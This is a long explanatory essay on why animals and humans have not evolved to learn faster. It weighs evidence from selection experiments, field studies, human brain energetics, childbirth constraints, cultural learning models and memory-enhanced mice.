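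### What does it cost to use a memory?

To isolate the disadvantage of using the ability to learn, a researcher has to compare animals that have the same genes when only some of them have to learn. Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, made this comparison by forcing flies to learn repeatedly, and reported such a disadvantage.

Long-term memory has a drawback of this kind. Mery and Kawecki showed in 2005 that forming a long-term memory made flies less able to survive without food or water, which fits the first section's finding that the starved flies died 20% earlier. Plaçais and Preat reported in 2013 that hungry flies stop forming this type of memory. Liefting and colleagues, who describe both results, suggest that hungry flies stop because forming the memory makes them less able to survive.

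If flies can switch off an energy-intensive kind of memory when food runs out, and still use it when well fed, its energy use is a weaker reason for them to lack it altogether. Switching it off does limit what a hungry animal learns, so energy use could still explain slow learning in a species that is hungry most of the time.

Different types of memory may also compete with one another. In another breeding experiment that Liefting and colleagues mention, flies selected for one type of lasting memory got worse at another. An experimenter who tested only the first type would have seen only the improvement.

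### Guppies bred for bigger brains

A cruder way to breed better learners is to breed for brain size, assuming that more tissue means better learning. In *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defend an experiment in which they bred guppies this way. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* describes the procedure. Because the researchers could weigh a brain only after death, they let each pair produce at least two clutches before killing the parents. They then bred the next generation from the offspring of the pairs with the largest brains for their body length, and separately from the offspring of the pairs with the smallest. They ran three replicates, each starting with 75 pairs.

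*Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* reports that after two generations, the large-brained fish had brains 9% bigger than those of the small-brained fish. By the fifth generation, their brains were 15.4% bigger and had 11.9% more neurons. Large-brained females did better on a learning task that involved numbers, and *A larger brain confers a benefit* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014) reports that large-brained males learned the way through a maze faster. But the large-brained fish had smaller guts and produced fewer offspring.

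These costs are among the clearest in the literature, but larger brains also came with advantages. Large-brained female guppies survived better than small-brained ones when they shared their tank with predators. In males, genes for larger brains were associated with stronger sexual traits. Whether a large-brained guppy is worse off overall therefore depends on where it lives.

The gain in learning is also in dispute. Kotrschal and colleagues were replying to Healy and Rowe, who had challenged the conclusion that larger brains had produced better learning. In a later experiment, 96 females from the seventh generation did a task in which the correct choice kept switching, and brain size did not predict their learning strategies (*Brain size does not predict learning strategies*).

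The design also lacks an unselected group, since it compares only fish bred for large brains with fish bred for small ones. If the large-brained fish have fewer offspring, then there is a trade-off between brain size and fertility somewhere in that range, but ordinary guppies, which lie in between, may not have the best possible brain size.

### Wasps that seemed to pay nothing

Liefting and colleagues made the most thorough search for costs, in a parasitic wasp that lays its eggs in fly pupae, and found very little. They let females feed for an hour on pupae on blue or yellow paper, and a day later let them choose between the two colours in a T-shaped maze. They bred four populations from the wasps that learned best and four others at random.

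The learning score rose from 23 to 34 in ten generations. A score of 0 means that the wasps chose at random and 100 means that they all chose correctly, so correct choices rose from about 61.5% to 67%. The selected wasps matched the unselected ones in body size, body fat, number of eggs and number of offspring, and their brains were no larger. They remembered the colour at least as well over five days, so they had not sacrificed one kind of memory for another.

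Lifespan is the least certain of these results. The researchers followed 160 wasps from each group until the last one died after 62 days. At any given age, the death rate of the selected wasps was 1.22 times that of the others, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.88 to 1.69. Because the interval includes 1, the difference could be due to chance. But the interval also includes roughly 1.2 to 1.6, the range of ratios that would correspond to the 15% shorter life of the selected flies, depending on how steeply the death rate rises with age. So the experiment does not rule out that selection shortened the wasps' lives as much as it shortened the flies'.

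The wasps also had constant access to water and honey during the lifespan test, which may have hidden a cost. In flies, the costs that seem most important appear when food is scarce, and the wasp experiment did not test larvae competing for too little food.

The one sign of a disadvantage came after the tenth generation, when the researchers stopped selecting in some populations and selected only every six or seven generations in others. By generation 32, the populations with no further selection scored 8.5 points lower than those with occasional selection. Liefting and colleagues concluded that the ability was slowly fading and must therefore have a small disadvantage.

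Yet the populations without further selection still scored 16.6 points higher than the unselected ones after 22 generations. Even if they had started with the 25-point lead of the occasionally selected wasps, they would have lost only about 2% of it per generation. Any disadvantage of faster learning must have been slight under those conditions.

The lead may not have shrunk. Scores varied so much between generations that the researchers could not compare generation 32 with generation 10, so they compared populations within generation 32 instead. By then the occasionally selected wasps had gone through three more rounds of selection, and some of the 8.5-point gap could come from their further improvement. An ability can also fade even if it does the animal no harm. If it depends on particular combinations of genes, sexual reproduction will break them up once the experimenter stops favouring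 them. Nepoux and colleagues note that crosses between Kawecki's selected flies suggest such combinations matter for learning.

Liefting and colleagues suspect that they did not look for the most important disadvantages. Learning takes time, an animal performs badly while it is learning, and something it learns quickly may be wrong. These do little harm to a wasp kept in a glass vial with a supply of honey.

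### Do fast learners do better in the wild?

Field studies include the predators, hunger and mistakes that the laboratory leaves out. In exchange, they lose control over everything else.

Madden, Langley and colleagues (2018), in *The quick are the dead*, made use of the British practice of rearing pheasants in captivity and releasing them. They taught chicks that mealworms were hidden at one end of a board or, in the second year, under one of two colours, and then reversed the rule. At ten weeks they released the birds on a farm with no shooting or predator control. Of the 154 birds in the analysis, 76 were alive about two months later. The survivors had been about 30% slower to learn the reversed rule than the birds that died.

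Heavy birds that learned the original rule quickly were more likely to survive than heavy birds that learned it slowly, but among light birds the slow learners were more likely to survive.

The best explanation for the slow birds' survival is that fast reversal had little benefit on the farm. Feeders full of grain stayed in fixed places, and a bird that found one and stuck to it could avoid wandering past foxes. Because the world hardly drifted, the formula for the best learning rate would give a low rate. This explanation doesn't require the slow birds' brains to use less energy. If fast reversal did use more energy, it might have forced birds to spend longer searching for food in the open, but the fast birds were no lighter at release, and the researchers found no dead birds that had starved. Fast reversers had also explored more as chicks, which could have led them into danger, but exploration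 itself did not predict survival.

This result may not be reliable. When Madden and colleagues analysed the two years separately, the effect of reversal speed was significant only in the first. They also measured speed as the improvement between a bird's first 15 choices and its last 15, so a bird that worked out the new rule within 15 choices would have had little left to improve and would have counted as slow.

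Studies of bumblebees have produced contradictory results. Raine and Chittka (2012), in *No Trade-Off between Learning Speed and Associative Flexibility in Bumblebees*, restate their 2008 finding that the slowest-learning colonies collected about 40% less nectar than the fastest. This means the fastest collected about two-thirds more than the slowest, a bigger advantage than the newspaper account gave. They then tested whether quick learners form habits too firmly and are slow to change them. Bees that were fast to learn that yellow flowers held the best nectar were also fast to switch to blue, and they seemed to remember better overnight.

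Yet in 2017 Raine, who had worked on both earlier studies, reported with Evans and Smith that fast-learning bumblebees foraged for less of their lives and collected less over their lifetimes. The 2008 study compared whole colonies, while this one followed individual bees. A colony's nectar income at a given time can't be used to predict how long its workers will last, and a shorter working life is the kind of drawback one would expect from the results in flies. Two studies with opposite results cannot settle whether a colony of fast learners ends up ahead.

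In *Cognitive performance is linked to fitness in a wild primate*, Fichtel, Henke-von der Malsburg and Kappeler (2023) tested 198 wild mouse lemurs, small nocturnal primates from Madagascar. The tests covered problem solving, memory for places, impulse control and understanding how pulling a string brings food closer. Among the 147 animals that took at least three tests, those with better combined scores lived longer. So did those that explored more, although explorers had worse scores. Fichtel and colleagues think that being careful and accurate may work about as well as being fast and bold. If so, selection would not consistently favour either strategy.

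These tests did not measure learning speed directly. Rochais, Schradin and Pillay (2023) did so in *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice*, and found no link between survival and how accurately mice learned which of two doors led home. Mice that were better at escaping from a box survived longer, but mice that were better at opening lids to get food died sooner. Rochais and colleagues suggest that the bolder mice opened more lids and also took more risks outdoors. Chance is also a plausible explanation. Of the 24 significance tests in their main table, about one should come out positive by luck, and four did, all by a narrow margin.

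### What 211 relationships add up to

A few studies like these can support almost any view, so the overall pattern matters more. The 2025 review by Madden and colleagues covered 211 relationships between fitness and how fast animals learned or how well they remembered or controlled themselves. Most were not statistically significant. Better performance went with higher fitness in 48 and lower fitness in 14.

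The reviewers planned a meta-analysis, which would have combined effect sizes, but decided that the studies could not support one. They counted significant results instead. This method, called vote counting, treats a small study that finds nothing as evidence of no effect, when the study may have been too small to detect one.

Suppose that faster learners had higher fitness in every species, with a correlation of 0.2, and that every study followed 40 animals. Each study would then have about a 23% chance of finding a significant result. The table shows what the review would have found in that case, and if cognition had no effect on fitness in any species.

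| | Not significant | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the review found | 149 | 48 | 14 |
| Expected if there is no effect anywhere | about 200 | about 5 | about 5 |
| Expected if there is a weak positive effect everywhere | about 162 | about 49 | 0 |

The 149 non-significant results are not evidence that learning speed is unimportant, because a weak advantage in every species would produce even more of them. The 14 negative results are harder to reconcile with a universal advantage. They suggest that animals that learn faster or better sometimes fare worse, as the pheasants apparently did.

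But some of the positive results may not be real. Madden and colleagues found that larger studies reported positive results less often, even though larger samples make real effects easier to detect. We would expect this if researchers and journals tend to publish small studies only when they find something. Nearly 70% of the significant relationships also applied only under some restriction, such as to one sex or one age group, and none of the researchers had registered their plans in advance. Checking males, females, young and old separately gives a researcher more chances to find a pattern by luck.

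Another problem is that none of these studies measured an animal's total contribution to later generations. The best counted the young that reached independence in a single year, although many of the species breed for several years. Partial measures can mislead. In great tits, for example, females that could solve a problem laid more eggs than those that could not, but they were also more likely to desert their nests. Sol and colleagues report that the two effects left little or no overall selection for problem-solving, so counting only eggs would have shown an advantage that mostly or entirely disappeared later. Such errors probably favour positive results, because researchers tend to look at the parts of life where they expect cognition to help, and the disadvantages may appear elsewhere, such as in larvae short of food.

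### What would a population at its peak look like?

If the trade-off reading is right, fast learners and slow learners should both do worse than average ones. Suppose animals one standard deviation above or below the average leave 5% fewer offspring, and those two standard deviations away leave 20% fewer. The correlation between learning speed and fitness is then exactly zero, because the losses among fast learners and slow learners cancel out. A study that tests only for a straight-line relationship will not find one, however good its measurements are.

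Researchers need enough animals at both extremes to detect the peak. Sol and colleagues point out that this takes larger samples than detecting selection in one direction. In a study of 40 animals, only about two will be more than two standard deviations from the average.

Weak selection for faster learning is also hard to detect. Suppose an animal that learns one standard deviation faster than average leaves 5% more offspring over its life. The number of offspring also varies for other reasons, and if its standard deviation is half its average, its correlation with learning speed will be only 0.1. A study would need nearly 800 animals to have an 80% chance of detecting that correlation. The pheasant, lemur and striped mouse studies each had fewer than 200, so on their own they can't distinguish a population already at its optimal learning speed from one still evolving to learn faster.

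Over evolutionary time, though, a 5% advantage is large. The standard formula for how fast a trait evolves, the breeder's equation, is:

change per generation = heritability × selection differential

Heritability is the share of the variation that offspring inherit. The selection differential is the difference between the parents' average, weighted by their number of offspring, and the population average, and here it is 0.05 standard deviations. If heritability is 0.3, the population gains 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 standard deviations per generation, or a full standard deviation in about 67 generations. After 10,000 generations it would have gained an absurd 150 standard deviations. Selection that strong cannot have pushed steadily in the same direction for long in a species that still has inherited differences in learning.

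So even an advantage too small for field biologists to detect would have been too big to last. This suggests that, averaged over many generations, faster learning has brought such species little or no net benefit. The calculation does not establish why. Large benefits may have been offset by equally large costs, faster learning may have made little difference either way, or selection may have favoured fast learners in some years and slow ones in others. The calculation also does not apply to species that lack heritable variation in learning, which may include Australian magpies.

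Comparing populations of the same species can help explain why some have weaker memories than others. The most complete research so far is on mountain chickadees, which hide food. According to Sol and colleagues, birds with better spatial memory are more likely to survive the winter. Populations that face different winters also differ in spatial memory and hippocampus size, and these differences persist when researchers raise nestlings from those populations under identical conditions. Selection can evidently adjust this kind of memory to local needs, so a population with weaker memory is unlikely to have it because it lacks the genes for a better one.

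Even comparing the chickadee populations doesn't test the local-optimum explanation, because these populations, like the bred flies, wasps and guppies, have only slightly different versions of the same nervous system.

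## Would a faster-learning brain have paid for itself in human ancestors?

Nobody has bred humans for fast learning, so we have to estimate the drawbacks and benefits a faster-learning brain would have had for our ancestors. The easiest drawback to quantify is the extra energy it would have used.

### What would two more watts cost?

The adult human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of the energy the body burns at rest, or roughly 20 watts. According to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, the brain's share of resting energy is only about 8% in monkeys and apes and 3% to 4% in most mammals.

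Suppose a faster-learning brain was 10% bigger and used 10% more energy. It would need 2 more watts, or about 41 kilocalories a day, which is less than the energy in half a banana.

*Take it to the limit* (Cordey, Webb and Haeusler, 2023) lists measurements of women's daily energy use. In the Gambia, Nepal and Colombia, the averages for women who were neither pregnant nor breastfeeding ranged from 2,072 to 2,435 kilocalories. The larger brain would have raised these women's energy needs by about 2%.

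The larger brain's extra 41 kilocalories a day are trivial in a normal season, but in a famine they should be compared with the shortfall, not the whole diet. Suppose a woman has 5 kilograms of fat to spare, which hold about 38,500 kilocalories. If her food falls 300 kilocalories short each day, her reserves will last 128 days. With the larger brain, the shortfall is 341 kilocalories and her reserves will last 113 days.

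### The brain's demand peaks in childhood

The energy demand would have been much greater in young children. Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues (2014), in *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, used existing brain scans to calculate how much glucose the brain takes up from birth to adulthood. At birth, this was equivalent to 53% of resting energy use in boys and 60% in girls. It peaked in childhood at 66% in boys and 65% in girls, or about 43% of all the energy a child needs in a day. Older estimates had put the peak at birth.

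The peak comes at about age five, when the brain takes up twice as much glucose as an adult's. Brain size can't explain this, since a five-year-old's brain is no bigger than an adult's. Aronoff, Ragin and colleagues (2022), in *Why do humans undergo an adiposity rebound?*, attribute it mainly to synapses, the connections between neurons. Children grow far more of these than they will keep, and experience helps determine which ones survive. If this surplus is part of how children learn so much, the energy cost of learning may depend more on the number of connections than on the size of the brain. (The peak may be up to 30% lower when researchers measure oxygen instead of glucose.)

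At the peak, boys' brains take up 167 grams of glucose a day and girls' brains 146 grams, which is roughly 540 to 620 kilocalories. A brain that used 10% more would need almost 60 extra kilocalories a day, about 4% of the child's daily needs. Children also have the least body fat at around this age. Suppose a child has one kilogram of fat to spare and eats 150 kilocalories a day less than they need. The fat would last 51 days, but only 37 if the brain needed another 60 kilocalories a day. The larger brain therefore shortens the time the child's reserves last by 29%, compared with 12% for the woman.

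Children gain weight most slowly when the brain's demand for energy is highest, and faster as that demand falls. Kuzawa and colleagues take this as evidence that children grow slowly to compensate for the energy their brains use. In *A model for brain life history evolution*, the energy needed to build and maintain a brain also leads to slow growth in childhood.

Growth itself uses too little energy to explain much of this. *A Theory of Human Life History Evolution* (Kaplan, Hill and colleagues, 2000) reports that hunter-gatherer children gain about 2.1 kilograms a year between ages five and ten. A gram of new tissue contains around 2 kilocalories, so this growth stores only about 12 kilocalories a day, a fiftieth of what the brain uses. Slow growth must save energy mostly by keeping the body small, which makes it need less energy to run. The Conversation's *Why do human children stay so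 small for so long* offers a related explanation, that small bodies have less muscle to compete with the brain for glucose.

The evidence for a trade-off within individual children is weaker. Aronoff and colleagues measured blood flow to the brain, which tracks its energy use, in 42 children aged 12 or under. Flow peaked at 5.6 years, close to the age at which body mass index was lowest (4.9 years). But children with unusually high flow for their age were not unusually thin. The study was small, and well-fed children may eat enough to fuel a more active brain and still store more fat, so the result doesn't rule out a trade-off in underfed children.

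These figures give a rough idea of how much extra food faster learning had to provide. A couple with three young children would need 9,000 kilocalories a day if each adult needed 2,400 and each child 1,400. Brains that used 10% more energy would add about 260, so the family would have to find about 3% more food to make up for it.

### How much learning does a bigger brain buy?

So far the example has assumed that a bigger brain learns faster. Among humans, brain size and test scores are only modestly correlated. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 86 studies of more than 26,000 people and confirmed that brain volume and IQ are positively correlated, but noted that estimates from earlier reviews differed considerably. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* lists several of these correlations,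 from 0.24 across all studies to 0.39 for healthy adults who took better tests. The largest single sample, of 18,426 people in the UK Biobank health study, gave 0.28. Bostrom and colleagues used about 0.4, which now looks too high.

A correlation of 0.28 means that brain size accounts for about 8% of the variation in scores. Suppose the standard deviation of brain size among people of the same sex is 8% of the average. A 10% larger brain is then 1.25 standard deviations larger, and the expected difference in scores is 1.25 × 0.28 = 0.35 standard deviations, or about five IQ points.

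Even this probably overstates the effect of size itself, because good nutrition and health may increase both brain size and scores. Men have larger brains than women on average, yet their average intelligence differs very little or not at all, so other features of the brain must be able to make up for size. Intelligence tests also don't directly measure how many examples a person needs to learn something. A larger brain does not guarantee faster learning, as with the guppies bred for large brains.

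So the family in the example would need 3% more food for what might be a five-point difference in IQ. Nobody knows whether that difference would have brought in 3% more food. But a mutation that improved learning without adding tissue or synapses would not have needed this extra energy, so the brain's high energy use does not show that every kind of faster learning would have required too much food.

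### Does the birth canal limit the brain?

In 1960 the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn used the term "obstetrical dilemma" for the conflict between large-headed babies and a pelvis suited to upright walking. He suggested that humans resolved it by evolving to give birth at an earlier stage of the baby's development. A human newborn's brain is less than 30% of its adult size, compared with about 40% for a chimpanzee's.

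Dunsworth, Warrener and colleagues (2012) disputed this account in *Metabolic hypothesis for human altriciality* (altriciality is helplessness at birth). Human pregnancy lasts 37 days longer than expected for a primate of the mother's weight. The researchers also calculated that a baby born with 40% of its adult brain size would have a brain of 640 cubic centimetres, instead of 350 to 400, and would need a pelvic opening about 3 centimetres wider. Some women already have a pelvis that wide, and the researchers found no evidence that it makes walking less efficient.

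They proposed that the mother's metabolism sets the limit instead. The fetus needs more and more energy, and labour begins when the mother can no longer supply it. They put her maximum energy use at about 2.1 times what she uses at rest when not pregnant.

That ceiling came from a study of only 12 British women. Cordey and colleagues combined 12 studies covering 303 women, and in four of the studies average energy use went above the supposed ceiling by week 36. On average, energy use kept rising until birth. They also calculated that a fetus would have to weigh 4.9 kilograms to push its mother over the ceiling in week 40, but the babies in these studies averaged 3.35 kilograms. So a metabolic ceiling at that level probably doesn't trigger most births.

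Energy may still have some influence on the timing of birth. *Maternal-fetal conflict and the timing of birth* notes that twins arrive earlier than single babies, and triplets earlier still, long before any of them is too big for the birth canal. Premature birth is also more common in underweight mothers. But according to *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution*, a mother's sustained energy use peaks during breastfeeding, not pregnancy. If a mother's energy did limit her child's brain, it may have done so mainly after birth.

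The evidence that the pelvis involves a trade-off has become stronger, although not for quite the reason Washburn gave. Xu, Kun and colleagues (2025), in *The genetic architecture of and evolutionary constraints on the human pelvic form*, measured the pelvis in scans of 31,115 people. Women with narrower birth canals had more emergency caesareans and more obstructed labour. Wider canals were associated with more incontinence and prolapse (pelvic organs slipping out of place). They were also associated with a slower walking pace and more hip arthritis, but less back pain, so the evidence about movement is mixed. Genes accounted for 32% to 48% of the variation in pelvic proportions, so a lack of suitable genetic variation is unlikely to be what kept the canal narrow.

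Xu and colleagues found no link between the shape of the pelvis and the length of pregnancy. This counts against the idea that narrow hips led to early birth, but not against the rest of the obstetrical dilemma, the conflict between the baby's head and the mother's pelvis. *There is an obstetrical dilemma* defends that conflict while accepting that human pregnancy is not cut short.

Other species face the same conflict. *Comparative primate analysis shows that humans are not unique* (Torres-Tamayo, Schlager and colleagues, 2026) found that humans have the tightest fit between a newborn's head and its mother's pelvis of any ape, but that some monkeys have a tighter one. A newborn squirrel monkey's head is larger than the opening in its mother's pelvis. During labour her ligaments relax and her hipbones temporarily separate, which doubles the area of the opening. A small pelvis can evidently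 evolve to let a very large head through, but birth can still be dangerous. In one captive colony, 16% of squirrel monkeys were stillborn. Such a flexible pelvis might also make it harder to walk upright.

*Humans are not unique* (Grunstra, 2026) uses a "cliff-edge" model to explain why difficult births persist. Larger newborns survive better until they are too large to pass through the birth canal, when the risk of death suddenly rises. If making the average baby slightly larger would save five more babies in every thousand from dying of weakness but cause five more to get stuck and die, selection would no longer favor larger babies, even though most mothers could deliver one.

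The mother's pelvis limits brain size at birth much more than adult brain size, because over 70% of the brain's growth comes after birth. A species that needed a larger adult brain could in principle grow more of it after birth, but its young would then have to depend on adults for longer.

### The price of a long childhood

Human children already depend on adults for a long time. Kaplan and colleagues compared hunter-gatherers with wild chimpanzees and found that women in the three societies with birth records had their first child at 19.7 years on average, while chimpanzees had theirs at 14.3. Only 60% of the hunter-gatherer children lived to age 15, though just 35% of chimpanzees did. Where researchers had also recorded who acquired the food, children had eaten more than a quarter of their expected lifetime calories by age 15 but had acquired less than 5% of the calories they would ever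 acquire.

The same data allow a rough estimate of how much another year of childhood would reduce reproduction. The women had their last child at 39.0, and births were about 41 months apart when the earlier child survived. That gives about 19 years of childbearing and six or seven births. Starting a year later, with everything else unchanged, would mean 0.3 fewer births, a loss of about 4%. Some girls would also die during the extra year. Selection against a longer childhood would therefore be strong unless the extra year made adults considerably better at surviving or raising children.

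Kaplan and colleagues argue that childhood did bring such a benefit. Hunter-gatherers live on nutritious foods, such as large game, that take many years to learn to obtain. Skilled adults produce far more than they eat and feed the young with the surplus. They also live long enough to make the years of learning worthwhile. A 15-year-old hunter-gatherer could expect another 39 years of life, compared with 15 for a chimpanzee of the same age. In Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact*, Kuzawa adds that the demands of childhood learning slowed growth and delayed maturity, and this gave children more time to learn.

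This theory makes slow learning more puzzling. If childhood is long because there is so much to learn, a child who learned faster could have grown up sooner. By the calculation above, growing up a year sooner would have been worth about 4% more births, more than enough to outweigh the need for slightly more food.

Children may have been limited by how often they saw examples and how fast their bodies grew, rather than by how fast their brains learned. A boy learning to hunt may see fresh tracks only a few times a week, and the season for a particular fruit comes once a year. Needing fewer examples would help him, but he would still have to wait for each one. He also can't bring down large game until he is big and strong enough, however much he knows. If children had to wait for their bodies to grow anyway, learning these skills earlier would not have made them adults any sooner.

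### Is it worth learning what you can copy?

A person can often skip the slow part of learning by copying someone else. *Cultural evolution with uncertain provision of learning resources* gives the example of the Pythagorean theorem. Few people have proved it, but those who learned it from others get equally correct answers. If a neighbour already knows which roots are poisonous, being able to work it out quickly yourself brings little advantage.

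But copying has a weakness, which the anthropologist Alan Rogers demonstrated with a simple model in 1988. Suppose there is one right way to behave, worth 100 points, and before each generation there is a 10% chance that it changes. Learners always find the right behaviour by trial and error, which costs them 40 points, so they end up with 60. Copiers pay nothing and imitate a random member of the previous generation. If *p* is the share of copiers, the chance *h* that a copier gets it right is:

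*h* = 0.9 × (1 − *p* + *ph*)

The 0.9 is the chance that the right behaviour has not changed, and the part in brackets is the chance that the person copied had it right. When copiers are rare, *h* is close to 0.9 and they get about 90 points, so they multiply. They then increasingly copy other copiers, whose behaviour may be generations out of date. Their numbers stop growing when copying is worth no more than learning, which happens at *h* = 0.6. Solving the equation gives *p* = 0.83, so about five people in six now copy, and everyone gets 60 points, the same as if nobody copied.

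Researchers call this Rogers's paradox because culture seems to have helped humans so much. *When does selection favor learning from the old?* found that the paradox survives when the model includes people of different ages. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, replied that culture can raise average fitness if it makes individual learning more accurate or reduces the fitness lost to it. One way is to copy first and use trial and error only if the copied behaviour fails. If everyone does this and loses no points by checking the copied behaviour, people have to learn for themselves only in the 10% of generations when the right behaviour has changed. They lose 4 points on average, which leaves them with 96.

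In the model, copying also affects selection for faster learning. Suppose a new gene halves the points lost to trial and error, from 40 to 20, and people inherit it independently of any tendency to copy.

| Population | Average score | Average gain from the new gene at first |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone learns by trial and error | 60 | 20 |
| Rogers's mixture of learners and copiers | 60 | about 3 |
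| Everyone copies first, then checks | 96 | 2 |

When everyone copies others and checks what they copy, culture makes people much better off but reduces the benefit of being good at trial and error to a tenth. This could be one reason human ancestors did not evolve to learn faster on their own.

Faster learning can be more useful when there are thousands of things to learn instead of one. Joseph Henrich, another researcher on cultural evolution, argues that human groups accumulated more know-how than anyone could invent in a lifetime, and that this favoured brains that were good at acquiring it. Copying is itself a form of learning. Suppose a child can pick up 600 skills before adulthood. If the group has 1,000 skills, a child who learns 10% faster will acquire 60 more. If it has only 500, both children will learn them all, and the faster one will finish a little earlier.

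Which case is closer to the truth depends on whether our ancestors ran out of things to learn. Kaplan and colleagues found that hunter-gatherer men kept getting better at acquiring food until the middle of adulthood, long after they were fully grown. That suggests they still had more to learn, so a faster learner would have benefited. But the benefit would have gone mostly to people who were quick to learn from others, which is a different ability from needing few examples when learning alone.

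### Which costs are left?

Modern food and medicine have removed some of these costs, at least for people who have access to both.

| Cost of a faster-learning brain | For human ancestors | With plenty of food and good medical care |
|---|---|---|
| More energy for adults | Small, except in famines | Gone |
| More energy for children | Serious in lean seasons | Gone |
| A larger head at birth | Could kill mother and child | Mostly gone, because surgeons can deliver the baby |
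| A longer childhood | More deaths before adulthood and fewer births | Few deaths, but more years of care and later independence |
| Learning from misleading examples, or overwriting old knowledge | Present | Still present |

Many people still lack that access. Grunstra cites an estimate that 223 mothers died for every 100,000 live births in 2020. Undernourished children tend to do worse on cognitive tests, and they would be the least able to supply a brain that needed more energy.

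Having fewer children still lowers evolutionary fitness, but many people now choose to have children late or not at all, so they might gladly have fewer in exchange for learning faster.

A well-fed adult could easily spare the extra 41 kilocalories a day that a 10% bigger brain would use. But eating more does not make anyone's brain bigger or quicker to learn, because the genes that build it spread among people who often went hungry.

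## What happens when a limit on learning is removed?

Researchers can remove some limits on learning by altering a gene or giving a drug, then check whether something else gets worse, as the trade-off explanation predicts.

In their 2011 paper on why we aren't smarter already, Hills and Hertwig started from the finding that mice remember better when given extra NMDA receptors, which help the brain form memories. As far as they knew, no natural population has this seemingly trivial change. They inferred that better memory has drawbacks that eventually outweigh its benefits. Their evidence was that some drugs help only up to a point, and that people with one exceptional ability often do badly at something else. They did not claim that the human mind is optimal or that nobody could improve it.

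### Can attention be too strong?

Hills and Hertwig use a model of attention to explain why a drug might help some people and harm others. Suppose each further second that someone spends on a goal brings less than the one before, and switching to another goal takes *T* seconds. If *F(t)* is the total gain from *t* seconds on one goal, the average gain per second is *F(t)* / (*t* + *T*). The best time to switch is when the gain from one more second has fallen to that average:

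*F′(t)* = *F(t)* / (*t* + *T*)

In the paper's illustration, *F(t)* = 1 − e^(−0.6*t*) and *T* = 5, which makes the best time to spend on a goal about 2.9 seconds. If a drug doubles the time a person spends on each goal, someone who normally spends 1.5 seconds will do 14% better, while someone who normally spends 3 seconds will do 15% worse.

Some trials found roughly this pattern. Hills and Hertwig cite a 2005 experiment in which modafinil, a drug that promotes wakefulness, helped only volunteers with lower IQs. In a 2009 experiment, amphetamine improved the scores of weak performers on a word puzzle but lowered those of strong performers.

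Later research suggests that the average benefit of such drugs is small. In 2020, Carl Roberts and colleagues combined trials in healthy adults who were not short of sleep. Modafinil improved cognitive performance by 0.12 standard deviations and methylphenidate (Ritalin) by 0.21, while dextroamphetamine had no significant effect. A gain of 0.21 would move a person from the 50th percentile to the 58th. Methylphenidate improved recall, the result most relevant to learning, by 0.43 standard deviations.

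In a 2023 trial, Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave healthy volunteers each of the three drugs and a placebo on different days. The volunteers had to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit within a weight limit. On the drugs, they spent longer and tried more combinations but chose less valuable sets. Those who were above average on the placebo tended to be below average on the drugs, and vice versa.

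Luck could explain part of this pattern. If researchers identify weak performers by their scores without a drug, some of those people will have had a bad day and will do better next time whatever they take. But luck can only move scores back toward the average, not put the strong performers below the weak ones, so it does not explain the reversal that Bowman and colleagues found. They attributed the reversal to more random searching, which differs from the excessive focus in Hills and Hertwig's model.

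An inverted U shows that there is a best level of attention, but not that people are already at it. The average benefits could be small because most people are near the peak, or because a pill that acts on the whole brain may do harm in one region while it helps in another. Apart from the recall result, these trials mostly concern attention and effort, so they provide little evidence about how many examples a person needs to learn something.

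### Mice with extra NR2B

The most famous mice with improved memory come from a 1999 experiment by Ya-Ping Tang, Joe Tsien and colleagues. They altered the NMDA receptor, a protein that opens only when another neuron releases the chemical glutamate while the receiving neuron is already active. Calcium then flows in and triggers changes that can strengthen the connection between the two neurons for a long time. Neuroscientists call this strengthening long-term potentiation.

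NMDA receptors contain different subunits. *Plasticity of NMDA receptor NR2B subunit in memory and chronic pain* (Zhuo, 2009) reports that current fades three to four times more slowly in receptors with the NR2B subunit than in those with NR2A. A receptor with NR2B can therefore register two events that are further apart in time. Newborn brains have a lot of NR2B, which other subunits partly replace as the animal matures. Tang and colleagues made mice produce extra NR2B in the forebrain, so that adults had receptors more like those of young animals.

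Rapid bursts of stimulation strengthened connections in the hippocampus of these mice more than in normal mice. According to Lee's 2014 review, *Genes and signaling pathways involved in memory enhancement in mutant mice*, they were better at finding a platform hidden under water and at remembering the place and the signal that had come with an electric shock. They were also quicker to lose their fear when the shocks stopped. In later experiments, they had better working memory and kept their advantage in old age. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2009), in *Genetic Enhancement of Memory and Long-Term Potentiation but Not CA1 Long-Term Depression*, improved memory in rats by the same method.

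A drawback soon emerged. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2001), in *Genetic enhancement of inflammatory pain by forebrain NR2B overexpression*, found that the mice reacted normally to brief pain but more strongly to inflammation. The review *Investigation of Molecular Mechanism of Chronic Pain in the Anterior Cingulate Cortex* reports that after an injection of formalin, an irritant, the difference appeared only in the last phase of the response. After a different injection that causes longer inflammation, the mice were more sensitive to touch one and three days later.

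Zhuo, who worked on both experiments, argues that extra NR2B mimics an effect of inflammation in normal animals. Inflammation raises the amount of NR2B in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in pain, and drugs that block NR2B there make animals less sensitive. Lasting pain and memory therefore seem to depend on some of the same mechanisms.

This looks like the hidden drawback that Hills and Hertwig expected, but it doesn't explain why wild mice haven't evolved extra NR2B only in the hippocampus. The engineered mice had extra NR2B in the pain regions because the researchers had increased it throughout the forebrain. Evolution can be more selective, and Zhuo notes that different brain regions already contain different mixtures of NMDA subunits. If more NR2B in the hippocampus would improve memory without increasing pain, a trade-off can explain its absence only if it has some other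 disadvantage. It's also unclear how much the extra pain would harm a wild mouse, because an injured animal might rest longer and heal better, or it might starve.

### Do other changes have costs too?

Lee lists 47 kinds of genetically altered mice with better memory. The following examples show how much their side effects vary.

| Change | What improved | What got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Extra NR2B | Finding places, remembering fear, unlearning fear | Lasting pain |
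| Extra adenylyl cyclase 1 | Recognising objects | Unlearning fear |
| No FKBP12 in the brain | Remembering where a shock happened | Learning a platform's new position; more repetitive behaviour |
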